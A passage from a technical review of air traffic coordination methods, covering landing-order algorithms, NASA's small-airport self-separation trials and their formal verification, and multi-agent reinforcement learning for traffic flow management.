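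For each disputed cell and time, the aircraft have a ranking. An aircraft gets the cell if it ranks highest among those that can still reach the cell, and if it can use the cell to complete a path to the runway. The second condition stops an aircraft from blocking a cell it cannot use. The algorithm repeats this test, striking out the losing paths each time, until it has accepted or rejected every path. The accepted paths never conflict, whatever the ranking, and no aircraft could gain another without creating a conflict.

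The ranking therefore affects efficiency but not safety. Every conflict-free schedule, including the one with the least delay, results from some ranking. The proof gives each aircraft top priority in every cell along its path in that schedule. This requires knowing the schedule beforehand, so the theorem shows that the method can produce the best schedule but not how to find it. Heymann and colleagues suggest raising an aircraft's priority as its delay grows. They call such rules heuristics and report no simulation.

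Their worked example uses the arrival routes into San Francisco. With an arbitrary ranking, aircraft 1 may land at time 10 or 12, aircraft 2 at 14 or 16 and aircraft 3 at 6 or 8. Aircraft 2 could have landed at 12 without delay, but aircraft 1 has kept that time as a spare. If aircraft 1 had given it up, all three could have flown their direct routes and landed with no delay.

The method also gets harder with more aircraft. One version reduces the computing needed by settling each pair separately and letting an aircraft keep only the paths accepted in every pairing. In a small three-aircraft case, this left two aircraft with no path, although a better solution existed. Considering all the aircraft at once avoids this problem but takes the most computing.

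Either a central authority or the aircraft can run the method. In a two-aircraft example, each aircraft runs the same algorithm separately, and they get the same result because they start with the same lists and the same ranking. Heymann and colleagues do not explain how aircraft acting alone would agree on a ranking that keeps changing. If priority grows with delay, two aircraft that measure the delay slightly differently can both choose the noon slot again.

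### Freezing the data first

Ding's design is for small airports without a control tower, where pilots would keep their own aircraft apart. The aircraft freeze their data before any of them calculates the landing order. In NASA's concept for such airports, a ground module issues the order, and Ding moves that job into the cockpit.

Every aircraft carries the same scheduling program and a record of the others' broadcast positions and speeds. The steps are as follows:

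1. An aircraft that needs a new order, for example because it has just arrived, broadcasts a lock message.
2. The others stop updating their records and confirm the lock. If any confirmation is missing after three seconds, the aircraft cancels the attempt.
3. The aircraft that sent the lock calculates the order and the landing times. It gives up if this takes more than four seconds.
4. It broadcasts the result and unlocks the records, and the others plan their flights to match.

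In Ding's example, a fast Mooney and a slow Piper Cub are approaching at 3:00 p.m. The Mooney calls for a schedule and gets 3:25, and the Cub gets 3:47. Ten minutes later a Cessna, which is faster than the Cub, appears and runs the calculation again. It gives itself 3:42 and moves the Cub back to 3:50.

Once an aircraft enters the airspace right around the airport, its landing time no longer changes, but the program must still count it when scheduling others. Ding gives an example in which an aircraft already inside is due at 3:14, and a scheduler that ignored it would also give 3:14 to a faster newcomer. Correct gaps at the runway may not be enough, because two aircraft due to land three minutes apart can still come too close where their routes join, miles earlier, if the second to land is slower and has a head start. Ding added spacing rules for that stretch.

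The simulations used 4, 6, 8 or 10 aircraft over an hour at Waco, Texas. When the on-board program and a ground scheduler worked from the same frozen data, they gave the same order every time. This is a good check on the software, but two copies of one program should agree when given the same inputs. When new aircraft appeared or speeds changed during the run, delays and holding times were somewhat longer and more variable with the on-board program than with the ground scheduler.

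The dissertation's largest gains came from optimisation, not decentralisation. In a comparison between central schedulers, optimising cut total holding time by 52% on average relative to first come, first served, and the penalty for missing preferred landing times by 56%.

The aircraft also reached agreement using slightly outdated positions. With ten aircraft broadcasting ten times a second, the on-board calculation took about 0.12 seconds, so the aircraft had already broadcast newer positions by the time it finished.

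Ding assumes reliable radio channels and leaves open what happens if two aircraft send a lock at once. He suggests rejecting both and trying again, and thinks this would be rare because computers can distinguish messages sent milliseconds apart. But aircraft in his design broadcast every two seconds, since his three-second limit equals one and a half broadcast periods, so two aircraft could both send a lock in that interval before either heard the other. If both then retried after the same wait, they would clash again. Computer networks avoid this by making each sender wait a random time.

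### When messages go missing

No protocol can guarantee agreement over a radio link that may lose any message. The standard proof is the two generals argument, in which two generals must attack together or not at all but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

If some exchange of messages could guarantee that two generals act together, there would be a shortest such exchange. The general who sends its last message never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must match him, so he must also attack whether or not he receives it. The generals could therefore drop the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. The only plans that guarantee they act together are those that need no messages, such as never attacking.

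Flights 3 and 4 in the holding stack can face the same problem as the generals. Flight 4 is short of fuel, and Flight 3 offers to let it land first, but won't give up its slot until Flight 4 confirms. If that confirmation is lost, Flight 3 keeps the slot, Flight 4 believes it has it, and both leave for the runway. Adding another confirmation, from Flight 3 to Flight 4, only shifts the doubt to Flight 3, which can't be sure its message arrived.

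Practical protocols guarantee only that no two aircraft ever use the same slot, even if the aircraft do not all have the same information at every moment. So Flight 3 can permanently give up its slot before offering it to Flight 4, and Flight 4 can move up only after it receives the offer. If the offer is lost, nobody uses the slot. At 77 seconds per landing, this is a small loss of capacity, and the aircraft stay safely separated. Repeating the offer makes an unused slot unlikely. If one message in ten is lost at random, three copies are all lost one time in a thousand.

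Ding's method needs a confirmation from every aircraft, which becomes a weakness as the group grows. In a group of ten, the aircraft that sends the lock needs nine replies. If each has a 95% chance of arriving in time, all nine arrive only 63% of the time. Distributed databases, which face the same problem when they keep copies of data on several machines, usually require a majority instead. Six of the ten aircraft would have to accept an order before it counted. Any two groups of six share at least two members, and no aircraft accepts two orders in the same round of voting, so two different orders cannot both get a majority. If each reply still had a 95% chance of arriving in time, enough would arrive more than 99.9% of the time.

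Even when a majority agrees on a new landing order, an aircraft that misses the result may keep flying to its old slot. One solution is to give each order an expiry time, which every aircraft can check against satellite clocks, and to start the new order only after the old one expires. An aircraft that has heard nothing by then must assume it has no slot, and hold. This makes changes slower and works only for aircraft that can still wait. An aircraft on its final descent cannot wait, so the order has to be fixed before then. If an aircraft breaks off its landing, it has to ask the others for a new place.

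## Self-separation with an assigned order: NASA's small-airport trials

NASA's Higher Volume Operations concept, which Ding later modified, uses one computer on the ground to assign the landing order, so the aircraft don't have to agree on one. The computer tells each pilot which aircraft to follow, but pilots keep their own aircraft apart from others and decide when to start their approaches. NASA tested the concept with mathematical proofs, simulations and real flights, so it has far more evidence behind it than the 2011 proposal.

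The concept came out of the Small Aircraft Transportation System (SATS), a five-year research programme that NASA ran with the FAA and an industry consortium until 2005. Viken, Brooks and Johnson's *Overview of the Small Aircraft Transportation System Project Four Enabling Operating Capabilities* counts more than 3,400 underused small airports in the United States with a paved runway of at least 3,000 feet. Most had no control tower and lay outside radar coverage. In cloud, a controller cannot see the aircraft near such an airport and the pilots cannot see each other. The controller therefore follows a rule known as one-in/one-out, admitting an aircraft only after the previous one has landed or left.

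### Four places to wait

*Small Aircraft Transportation System, Higher Volume Operations Concept* (Abbott, Jones and colleagues, 2004) describes the normal procedure. In poor weather, a block of airspace around the airport becomes a Self-Controlled Area, with a radius of about 10 nautical miles and a ceiling of 3,000 feet. Pilots inside it separate themselves, while controllers separate aircraft outside it as usual. The approach path is T-shaped. Aircraft start from a fix at either end of the crossbar, fly to the middle, and turn down the stem to the runway. Aircraft can hold over each fix, called ANNIE and CATHY in NASA's example, at 2,000 and 3,000 feet, which makes four holding places.

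The Airport Management Module, a computer that would normally stand at the airport, receives the aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts and exchanges data messages with them. An arrival goes as follows:

1. A few minutes before reaching its fix, the aircraft asks the module for a place in the landing order.
2. If the area is full, the module replies "standby", and the aircraft holds at 4,000 feet or higher under a controller. The module also broadcasts the number of aircraft waiting, so the pilot can estimate the delay.
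3. When there is room, the module sends an entry message with the call sign of the aircraft to follow and the fix to use after a missed approach.
4. The pilot checks on a cockpit traffic display that the place below is free, and asks the controller for clearance to descend into the area.
5. Inside, the aircraft goes down to the lowest free altitude over its fix, and moves down again when the aircraft below leaves.
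6. The pilot starts the approach once the aircraft ahead is far enough along. Under the simplest rule, this is when it is 6 miles from the runway.

When traffic is light, the module can let an aircraft skip the stack and enter from the side at 2,000 feet.

The module limits arrivals because an aircraft that breaks off its landing (a missed approach) needs somewhere to hold. At an airport with a tower, a controller can find it a place. Without a controller, the module must reserve a holding place for every aircraft before letting it in. There are four places, so at most four arriving aircraft can be in the area at once, even if some are already on their way to the runway and their places are empty.

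Suppose aircraft A to D are holding and will land in that order, while E waits above ANNIE. The module has reserved places over ANNIE for A and C, and over CATHY for B and D.

| Moment | ANNIE, 2,000 ft | ANNIE, 3,000 ft | CATHY, 2,000 ft | CATHY, 3,000 ft | On approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | C | B | D | none |
| A has started its approach | C | empty, kept for A | B | D | A |
| A has landed, B is on approach | C | E | D | empty, kept for B | B |
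| Or: A has missed, B is on approach | C | A | D | empty, kept for B | B |

In the second row, E has to stay outside, although the place directly below it is empty. If A lands, E can take that place. If A misses its approach, it climbs to 3,000 feet over ANNIE and rejoins the order behind D, and E keeps waiting. This leaves each aircraft somewhere to go even if all four miss their approaches.

The module alternates the missed-approach fixes so that consecutive aircraft never climb away towards the same one. Otherwise a fast aircraft could catch up with a slow one that had broken off its landing just ahead. An aircraft that misses its approach and wants to divert to another airport has to hold until a controller clears it to leave, and it blocks all the others once the aircraft ahead of it have landed. Abbott and colleagues left this problem for further study.

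A bigger area with more places might not help much. Abbott and colleagues expect that extra missed-approach fixes may not significantly increase the number of landings.

### What the pilots may not decide

The concept gives pilots two of the four decisions that make up control, spacing and separation. Abbott and colleagues write that pilots would not be "required or allowed" to take responsibility for the order. The module also controls part of the flow by determining when an aircraft may enter.

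The module does very little else. It does not assign altitudes, separate aircraft or schedule departures. A pilot who wants to take off looks for a gap between arrivals on the cockpit display and then asks a controller for release. An early version also gave each aircraft a time to reach its fix, but NASA dropped this and left the timing to the pilots.

This division removes the disagreements that arise when aircraft work out the order themselves, because each crew needs to know only which aircraft to follow, and a single source tells them. A crew whose message is lost has no permission to enter, so it stays above the area under a controller's direction.

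The drawback is that the order is fairly crude. Abbott and colleagues call the module "more of a simple counter", and it grants entry in the order aircraft request it. Unlike Ding's optimising schedulers, it does not search for an order that would reduce delay, and pilots cannot swap places to compensate. Every new arrival also depends on this single central module.

### Three times the traffic

In *Monte Carlo Analysis of Airport Throughput and Traffic Delays*, Consiglio and Sturdy simulated one runway at an airport with no tower or radar. Half the operations were landings and half take-offs, and aircraft arrived at random intervals. Each run covered ten hours of traffic after a warm-up hour, and they repeated runs until they knew the average arrival delay to within two minutes.

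Under one-in/one-out, the airport could sustain 8 operations an hour, with an average arrival delay of 13.75 minutes. With the NASA procedures it could sustain 24. At 26 an hour the average arrival delay was 5.43 minutes, and queues began to grow out of control at about 28.

These are large gains, but the baseline procedure allows only one aircraft at a time because nobody can see where the others are. The study did not include a controller with radar, who could have put several aircraft on the approach at once. It therefore shows the benefit of giving someone a view of the traffic, but not whether pilots use that view better than a controller would.

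The second experiment sent 80% of the arrivals to one fix and 20% to the other. At 20 operations an hour, the average arrival delay was about five minutes, roughly twice as long as with balanced traffic. When every arrival used the same fix, the airport could sustain 18 operations an hour. The airport handled uneven traffic less well because the module allows no more than two aircraft per fix and will not move a waiting aircraft to the less busy fix. A controller outside the area could do that, but the simulated controller did not try to.

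The third experiment varied the gap between arriving aircraft. With the Pilot Advisor, a tool that recommends when to start the approach and how fast to fly, pilots could follow 3 miles behind the aircraft ahead. Without it, they had to wait until that aircraft reached the final approach fix, which left a gap of about 10 miles. At a demand of 30 operations an hour, the 3-mile gap allowed 14.4 landings and 13.0 take-offs. The 10-mile gap allowed only 9.4 landings, with 19.1 take-offs. An even split of demand would have produced at most 15 take-offs, so the mix of traffic may have been different in those runs.

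The main result seems to assume the 3-mile gap. At a demand of 30 an hour, the first experiment also gave a total of 27.4 operations, the sum of 14.4 and 13.0. The fairer figure for aircraft without the advisory tool is therefore about 9 landings an hour, still more than twice the 4 that one-in/one-out could sustain.

A ten-mile gap takes 6.4 minutes to fly at 94 knots, which allows 9.4 landings an hour, so the gap alone accounts for the limit. A three-mile gap would allow 31 at that speed, about twice as many as the simulated airport reached, so the four holding places probably set the limit in that case. With four places and 13 arrivals an hour, each aircraft can spend at most 18 minutes on average between entering the area and landing, and the approach alone takes 8 to 10 minutes at light-aircraft speeds.

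Consiglio and Sturdy simulated no equipment failures, emergencies or missed approaches, and every simulated pilot followed the procedures. Of these omissions, the lack of missed approaches matters most for throughput, because the concept is meant for bad weather, when missed approaches are most likely. If one approach in ten failed, 13 approaches an hour would produce fewer than 12 landings, and each aircraft that went around would occupy its place for longer.

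### Checking every position on the board

*Modeling and Verification of an Air Traffic Concept of Operations* (Muñoz, Dowek and Carreño, 2004) checked the rules while NASA was still developing them. The researchers divided the area into 15 zones, such as the runway or the 3,000-foot hold on the left, and turned the procedures into 24 permitted moves between zones. A program started with an empty area, tried every permitted move, and continued from every arrangement of aircraft it reached. It found 2,811 arrangements, and the researchers had proved with the proof checker PVS that it could not miss any.

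In the final version of the rules, every position had the properties they wanted:

- The area never holds more than four arriving aircraft.
- No two aircraft hold at the same altitude over the same fix.
- An aircraft that breaks off its landing always has a free altitude at its assigned fix.
- Aircraft land in the assigned order.

They also showed that the aircraft can never all block one another, and that if the module stops admitting aircraft, the area eventually empties.

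Muñoz and colleagues found nine problems in the original rules, one of them major, and made ten recommendations, all of which NASA accepted. Some recommendations only put into writing what the designers had assumed, such as that an aircraft should not descend into the 3,000-foot hold while another is there. The major problem concerned when an aircraft that has missed its approach gets its new place in the order. Originally, it got its place when it came close to its missed-approach fix.

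This could go wrong for the aircraft in the table. Suppose A and B both miss, and B, which is faster, gets close to CATHY before A gets close to ANNIE. B then joins the order behind D, whose fix is CATHY, so the module gives B the other fix, ANNIE, for its next attempt. But C already has a claim on one of the two places over ANNIE and A is on its way to the other, so three aircraft now have claims on two places. The researchers solved this by assigning the new place as soon as an aircraft breaks off its landing. A would then get ANNIE again and B would get CATHY, whichever flew faster. The concept document of August 2004 adopts this rule in its section on missed approaches, although a later section still describes the old one.

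The model ignores speed and distance, so any aircraft in it may move at any time. The program therefore also checked events that cannot happen, such as one aircraft passing through several zones while another stands still. Rules that are safe in all these cases do not depend on how fast a particular aircraft flies. But the model does not distinguish between two aircraft 6 miles apart on the approach and two side by side. If A and B left ANNIE and CATHY at the same time, they would start 10 miles apart and meet where the two arms of the T join.

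In *Formal Analysis of the Operational Concept for the Small Aircraft Transportation System* (Muñoz, Carreño and Dowek, 2006), the researchers therefore added distances and speeds, for arrivals only. They measured the gap between two aircraft along the path, so that aircraft at opposite ends of the crossbar have a gap of zero. A pilot may start the approach only when the gap to the aircraft ahead is at least S₀. The smallest gap that can then occur on the approach is

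S₀ − (L − S₀) × (v_max − v_min) / v_min

where L is the length of the approach, and v_min and v_max are the slowest and fastest speeds that any aircraft flies.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the leader flies as slowly as possible and the follower as fast as possible. In NASA's standard layout, the approach is 15 miles long, 5 along the crossbar and 10 down the stem. If the starting gap is 6 miles, the leader has 9 miles left to fly. With the follower at 120 knots and the leader at 90, the follower gains 1 mile for every 3 that the leader flies, so the gap shrinks to 3 miles by the time the leader reaches the runway. If two aircraft miss their approaches and head for the same fix, the guaranteed gap is 4.66 miles, because a third aircraft was between them in the order.

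Under the simplest starting rule, a leader 6 miles from the runway is already 9 miles along the path, so the starting gap is 9 miles and the same formula gives a guaranteed gap of 7. The guaranteed gap also depends heavily on the range of speeds. If the fastest aircraft flew at 150 knots instead of 120, a 6-mile starting gap would guarantee no separation, because the follower could catch up just as the leader reached the runway.

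With these distances included, the program found 2,768 positions and generated 117 statements about spacing. PVS checked a proof of each statement. Muñoz and colleagues also modelled a few abnormal events, including the loss of the module.

Umeno and Lynch (2006), in *Proving Safety Properties of an Aircraft Landing Protocol using Timed/untimed I/O Automata*, reached the same limit of four aircraft by a different method. They proved that the limit holds for an empty area and that no permitted move can break it, rather than listing the positions, and they checked the proof with PVS. Umeno (2007), in *Proving safety properties of an aircraft landing protocol*, extended this to a model with continuous movement and proved a minimum gap there too. These proofs make a mistake in the original reasoning very unlikely. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning describes real flights, because Umeno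 and Lynch rebuilt their first model from the earlier one, and any mismatch with the actual procedures would have carried over.

All the proofs depend on pilots following the rules. For example, if an aircraft flies to the wrong fix after a missed approach, both altitudes there may already be occupied. The concept has other safeguards against such errors, including an onboard program that warns pilots of conflicts. Muñoz and colleagues could not prove that their model matched NASA's procedures, because part of those procedures is described only in words. They reviewed the model with the designers instead.

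### Pilots, controllers and Danville

NASA then tested whether ordinary pilots could fly the procedures, first in simulators and then in a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aircraft. It chose pilots who were qualified to fly in cloud but had little experience, and asked them to fly by hand. In an early flight test, six pilots followed a simulated aircraft to a simulated airport without a tower.

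In the later experiments, all twelve pilots preferred the new procedures to one-in/one-out. They rated their workload as lower and kept more accurately to their speed and track, but held altitude equally well under both. The greater accuracy surprised the researchers, because the guidance instruments were the same in both cases. The researchers suggested that pilots anticipating their own next move paid more attention than pilots waiting for a controller to call. Twelve pilots are too few to show how often a crew would make a rare but dangerous mistake, such as following the wrong aircraft.

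Controllers from Philadelphia's TRACON and the Washington en-route centre also tested the procedures. In one simulation, controllers at an FAA laboratory in New Jersey handled traffic that included pilots flying NASA's simulators in Virginia. The procedures added little or nothing to the controllers' workload, according to Viken and colleagues, and most controllers liked handing responsibility to the crews. But they wanted clearer rules about who was responsible for what, better wording for clearances into and out of the area, and an area tailored to the airspace around each airport.

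The public demonstration took place at Danville, Virginia, in June 2005. AINonline's *Hangar Flying* (2006) lists the six aircraft as an FAA Convair 580 (a large twin-engine turboprop), a Piper Aztec, two twin-engine Cessnas and two Cirrus SR22s. They made instrument approaches to one runway within 30 minutes, with no instructions from controllers once they were inside the area. Visitors could follow the traffic on big screens that showed what the crews saw.

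Six approaches in half an hour is a rate of 12 an hour, which matches the number of landings in the simulated 24 operations. This is encouraging, but the demonstration lasted only half an hour, with chosen crews and full equipment, so it could show that the procedure works in the air but not how safe it would be in daily use. It also tested the entry rule, because with six aircraft and four places, at least two had to enter after others had landed.

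### Why it stayed a demonstration

When the programme ended, many questions were still open. Nobody had decided who would switch the area on and off, or how the module and the pilots would learn which runway was in use. NASA's researchers had not studied airports with two runways, and the FAA still had to carry out a full safety and hazard analysis.

The hardest problem was probably mixed traffic. An aircraft in the area needs a satellite receiver, equipment to send and receive ADS-B, a data link to the module, a traffic display and the software for the procedures. Pilots can separate themselves only from aircraft that broadcast their positions. Viken and colleagues write that the procedures fall back to one-in/one-out when an equipped aircraft has to follow an unequipped one. Early buyers would therefore have gained little at an airport where most other aircraft were unequipped, and their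 benefit would have grown only as other owners bought the equipment too.

NASA had designed the concept to be ready by 2010, but it does not appear to have entered regular service. It did influence planning, and Consiglio and Sturdy report that the federal office designing the next US air traffic system praised the Danville demonstration in its 2005 plan. Some of the equipment is now common because the FAA has required ADS-B transmitters in most busy airspace since 2020. However, that rule does not require a receiver or a traffic display, and there is still no ground module to assign the order.

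### An automatic controller on the ground

In *Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports*, Mahboubi and Kochenderfer (2015) thought owners of small aircraft would not buy new equipment, so they proposed a ground computer that tracks aircraft near an airport with its own sensors and gives pilots advice over the ordinary radio frequency. Pilots remain responsible for separation and may ignore the advice. In a shorter paper with the same title, Mahboubi (2015) estimates that almost 12,000 US airports have no tower and about 400 have one.

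This system is also for a different setting from NASA's, the traffic pattern, which is the rectangular circuit that aircraft fly around a runway before landing, mostly in clear weather. One computer uses information about all the aircraft together and can advise any of them on where to go next, so the computation is more centralised than in NASA's module. But pilots make every final decision here, whereas the order that NASA's module assigned was binding.

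Mahboubi and Kochenderfer treated the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation changes step by step, with probabilities that depend on the action taken. They divided the pattern and the airport into 27 locations, which four aircraft can occupy in 27⁴, or 531,441, ways. At each step the computer may tell one aircraft where to go next or send no message. An aircraft that receives advice follows it with probability α, and the others choose at random among the places they could reach next. The model applies a penalty of 1,000 points when two aircraft are in the same location, 10 points for each aircraft waiting on the ground, and an amount that the researchers varied for each message. A standard algorithm found the best action for every arrangement in six minutes on an ordinary processor.

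Advice was least useful when α was 0.5, meaning that the pilot followed it half the time. If the pilot has only two possible next moves, such advice has no effect. A pilot who always does the opposite is as easy to guide as one who always complies, because the computer learns to recommend the wrong move. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer note that nobody would want this in practice.

They then tested the policies in a more realistic simulation, in which aircraft had different speeds and did not all change location at once. They ran 1,000 cases with four aircraft, each until a near mid-air collision or until 20 hours had passed, and assumed that pilots followed 95% of the advice. With no advice, all 1,000 cases ended in a near-collision. With one of the better policies, about 900 did, but usually later, and the aircraft also spent more time in the air. The better policies issued about one message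 a minute or less, which four pilots sharing a frequency could probably handle.

The policy that sent the most messages did well in the simpler model but worse than sending none in the more realistic simulation. It readily sent waiting aircraft to the runway because the simpler model predicted that it could prevent any conflict afterwards, which it often could not do in the more realistic simulation. A policy that is optimal in its model can therefore make real traffic less safe if the model gets the timing wrong, and the same would apply to a policy that aircraft worked out among themselves.

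The near-collision rates are a poor guide to real airports, because the simulated pilots never looked out of the window. The computer also had every aircraft's exact position, and it gave no advice when two aircraft turned towards the runway from opposite sides. Mahboubi (2016), in *Automated air traffic control for non-towered airports*, dealt with some of these simplifications by using radar records to learn how pilots fly the pattern and by allowing for uncertain positions. Mahboubi's results also came from simulation.

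Georgia Tech (2026) describes newer software for these airports that combines the radio calls pilots already make with the movements of their aircraft to predict where they will go next. Its developers built it so that autonomous aircraft could fly among human pilots, but Sangeetha, the study's first author, thinks it could also warn pilots of a possible accident. In that role, it would leave pilots in charge of the landing order, spacing and separation.

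## Fixes as agents that regulate the flow

NASA's small-airport module and the 2011 holding stack both deal with aircraft that have almost arrived. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) instead regulates traffic flow, with decisions made between twenty minutes and eight hours ahead. It places a software agent at each of a number of fixes, and each agent sets how far apart aircraft must be when they pass its fix. Controllers still keep the aircraft separated.

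Four years before the 2011 proposal, they too argued that central routing lets small delays spread, because it relies on forecasts one to six hours ahead and so reacts slowly to weather. Their evidence is the total US delay for 2005, about 322,000 hours, which measures the size of the problem but doesn't show its cause.

### Why the fix and not the aircraft

Tumer and Agogino reject aircraft as agents, though they call them "perhaps the most obvious choice". With more than 40,000 flights a day, the system would be very large, and no single aircraft would gather enough experience to learn from. A fix stays in one place, which makes it easier to match a setting to its result. Planners can also switch agents on where they need them, for example around a storm. The crew's knowledge of its fuel or passengers, which Nikumbh and colleagues valued near the runway, matters much less hours before landing.

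The other reason was that controllers already impose miles-in-trail, so an agent could choose the number of miles and a controller could issue the instruction. Tumer and Agogino thought that free flight, in which aircraft choose almost any path, had more potential but was too radical to introduce soon. They also decided against letting fixes bid for aircraft, because flight plans would become unreliable and airports could not plan their gates.

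Each agent controls the flow through its fix by setting the gap between aircraft. At 450 knots, a gap of 25 miles lets 18 aircraft an hour through on one route, and a gap of 50 miles lets nine through. A larger gap thins out the traffic beyond the fix and makes aircraft before it slow down and queue. Later versions could also hold flights on the ground or reroute them.

### The score for the whole system

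All the agents work towards one score, G, for the state of the traffic z:

G(z) = −((1 − α) × B(z) + α × C(z))

B is a penalty for delay, C is a penalty for congestion, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The best possible score is zero. In most of the experiments α was 0.5.

The congestion penalty applies to sectors, the pieces of airspace that individual controllers or small teams handle. Whenever the number of aircraft k in a sector reaches the FAA's limit c, the penalty grows by 50 × e^(0.3 × (k − c)) at each time step. One aircraft over the limit adds about 67 points per step, five add 224 and ten add 1,004.

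The delay penalty uses a deadline for each sector, the time by which most aircraft would have left it without intervention. At every later step, each aircraft still in the sector adds the number of steps since the deadline to the penalty. An aircraft that stays ten steps too long adds 55 points and one that stays 20 steps too long adds 210, so a few very late flights can add more than many slightly late ones. The score does not include fairness between airlines.

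The weights matter a great deal. When Tumer and Agogino set α to 1, which removed the penalty for delay, the agents achieved a perfect score by requiring such large gaps between aircraft that they blocked all traffic.

### How an agent learns

The agents train in a simulator that runs the same few hours of traffic again and again. In each run, or episode, every agent picks a setting a and then receives a reward R. It keeps an estimate Q(a) of how good each setting is, and updates it by the rule

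new Q(a) = (1 − l) × old Q(a) + l × R

where l, the learning rate, was 0.5. An estimate of −400 followed by a reward of −300 becomes −350. Three times in four the agent then picks the setting with the best estimate, and otherwise it picks one at random, in case it has overlooked something better.

The agent has no other information. Its table has one entry for each setting and none for weather or traffic, so it learns one setting for one scenario. It would need retraining for different traffic.

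The simplest reward gives every agent the full value of G. Suppose fixes A, B and C feed a sector that can take 12 aircraft, and each fix sends in six aircraft if it imposes no restriction and four if it does. Suppose also that the congestion penalty is the square of the number of aircraft over the limit, and that each restriction subtracts 3 points for delay. If no fix restricts traffic, 18 aircraft enter, six too many, and the score is −36. If all three do, 12 aircraft enter, there is no congestion, and the score is −9.

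| Other fixes that restrict | Score if A does not restrict | Score if A restricts | Gain from A's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36 | −19 | 17 |
| One | −19 | −10 | 9 |
| Both | −10 | −9 | 1 |

A should restrict in every case, but it can easily learn the opposite from the shared reward. Suppose A's estimates for restricting and not restricting both start at −20. In the first episode, A does not restrict while B and C do. The score is −10, and A's estimate for not restricting rises to −15. In the second, A restricts while B and C happen not to. The score is −19, and A's estimate for restricting rises only to −19.5. A now favours not restricting, because the scores it learned from also depended on what B and C did.

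More episodes help less than one might expect, because half of each estimate always comes from the latest reward for that setting. The noise also grows with the number of agents. With 20 agents, an average of five choose at random in every episode.

### The difference reward

Tumer and Agogino's remedy is to reward each agent only for its own contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z − zᵢ + cᵢ)

Here zᵢ is agent i's action and cᵢ is a fixed default action. The second term is the score the system would have had if agent i had taken the default action and all the other agents had acted as they did.

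Suppose the default in the example is no restriction. A's difference reward in the first episode is then zero, because it took the default action. In the second it is −19 − (−36) = 17. If A's estimates for both actions start at zero, the estimate for restricting rises to 8.5 and the other stays at zero, so A correctly learns to restrict from the same two episodes. The last column of the table gives A's difference reward for restricting, which is positive whatever B and C do.

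This reward also gives A an incentive to improve the whole system, because the subtracted term does not depend on A's action. If the other agents' actions stay fixed, any change by A that raises its own reward by five points also raises G by five points.

The difference reward fails when agents can improve matters only together. Suppose a sector causes a flat penalty of 10 points unless two fixes both restrict traffic, and each restriction adds a penalty of 3. An agent that restricts alone gets a reward of −3, and discovers the benefit of restricting only if the other agent also restricts in the same episode. *The Power of Suggestion*, a later work on multi-agent teams outside air traffic, describes the same general weakness, that such rewards still rely on agents finding suitable joint actions at random.

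Computing time is a more immediate problem. Calculating an agent's difference reward exactly means running the simulator again without that agent's action, so 20 agents need 21 runs per episode. Tumer and Agogino therefore estimated the reward instead. The simulator takes seconds to count the aircraft in each sector, but turning those counts into penalties takes microseconds. Each agent keeps the average counts it has seen under each of its own settings and uses them to correct the latest count.

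Suppose A and B both restrict the flow and the sector holds 14 aircraft. If A has observed an average of 13 aircraft when it restricts and 15 when it does not, it correctly estimates that the sector would have held 14 − 13 + 15 = 16 without its restriction. The estimate works well as long as each aircraft is influenced mostly by one agent.

### The first experiments

The simulator was FACET, a NASA program that moves flights forward along their flight plans and counts the aircraft in each sector. More than 40 organisations used it. The 2007 experiments simulated 300 aircraft over four hours. In the first version, 200 of them passed through one congested area, and 20 agents controlled the spacing. A harder version sent the other 100 aircraft through a second congested area in a different part of the country, with 20 or 50 agents.

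The baseline was Monte Carlo estimation, which Tumer and Agogino call "a current industry approach". It tries random combinations of settings and keeps the best. The table gives average scores over 30 trials for two congested areas and 20 agents.

| Method | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Agents with the shared reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Agents with the exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
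| Agents with the better of two estimated difference rewards | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Agents with the exact difference reward, trained for longer | 44,100 | −219.9 |

The estimated reward came close to the best score with about a twentieth of the computing. With the same amount of computing, agents using the exact reward had only 100 episodes to learn in, because each episode needed so many runs.

According to the paper's abstract, the difference reward reduces congestion by up to 45% compared with the shared reward and by up to 67% compared with Monte Carlo. The scores in the table give 47% and 66%, so the percentages seem to measure the combined penalty for delay and congestion rather than congestion alone. They also can't be converted into minutes of delay or numbers of aircraft. Because the congestion penalty is exponential, taking two aircraft out of a sector that has ten too many cuts its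 penalty by 45%.

The baselines are also weak. Random search is a poor way to set 20 fixes at once, and the researchers did not compare their agents with a central optimiser or with the restrictions that FAA traffic managers would have chosen. The comparison with the shared reward is between two ways of training the same agents. The results therefore show that the difference reward is a good way to search for settings, but not that decentralised flow control beats centralised control.

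### Ground delays, reroutes and agents that interfere

*Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) let fix agents impose ground delays and reroute aircraft, as well as set the gaps between aircraft. The scenario had 300 aircraft, 40 agents and five hours of traffic, with 75 aircraft in a lightly congested area and 225 in a heavily congested one. In separate experiments, the agents chose gaps of 0, 25 or 50 miles; ground delays of zero, two or four hours; and whether to reroute none, half or all of the aircraft bound for their fix.

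Ground delays are harder to learn than spacing. If every agent orders the same delay, the congestion happens later, so some agents must delay their flights while others do not. The agents also interfere with one another when an aircraft passes more than one of their fixes. In these experiments, an aircraft given two different ground delays took the shorter one, so an agent could receive a reward for an order that had no effect.

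Interference makes the estimated difference reward inaccurate, because the estimate assumes that each agent acts on aircraft no other agent affects. Suppose four agents in a row each reroute half the aircraft that reach them. The first three divert 88% of the traffic, so the fourth diverts only another 6%, instead of the half it would divert alone. Agogino and Tumer therefore grouped agents on the same route and calculated the effect of each group's joint action. This works for small groups, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with group size. With three settings per agent, two agents have nine joint actions and five have 243.

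The group reward improved performance by up to 20% over methods that ignored the interference. In one test, 100 aircraft each had to pass two congested areas, and diverting too many of them congested a third. Compared with agents that ignored the group effect, those that calculated it exactly, using simulations run beforehand, did significantly better, but those that only estimated it did no better.

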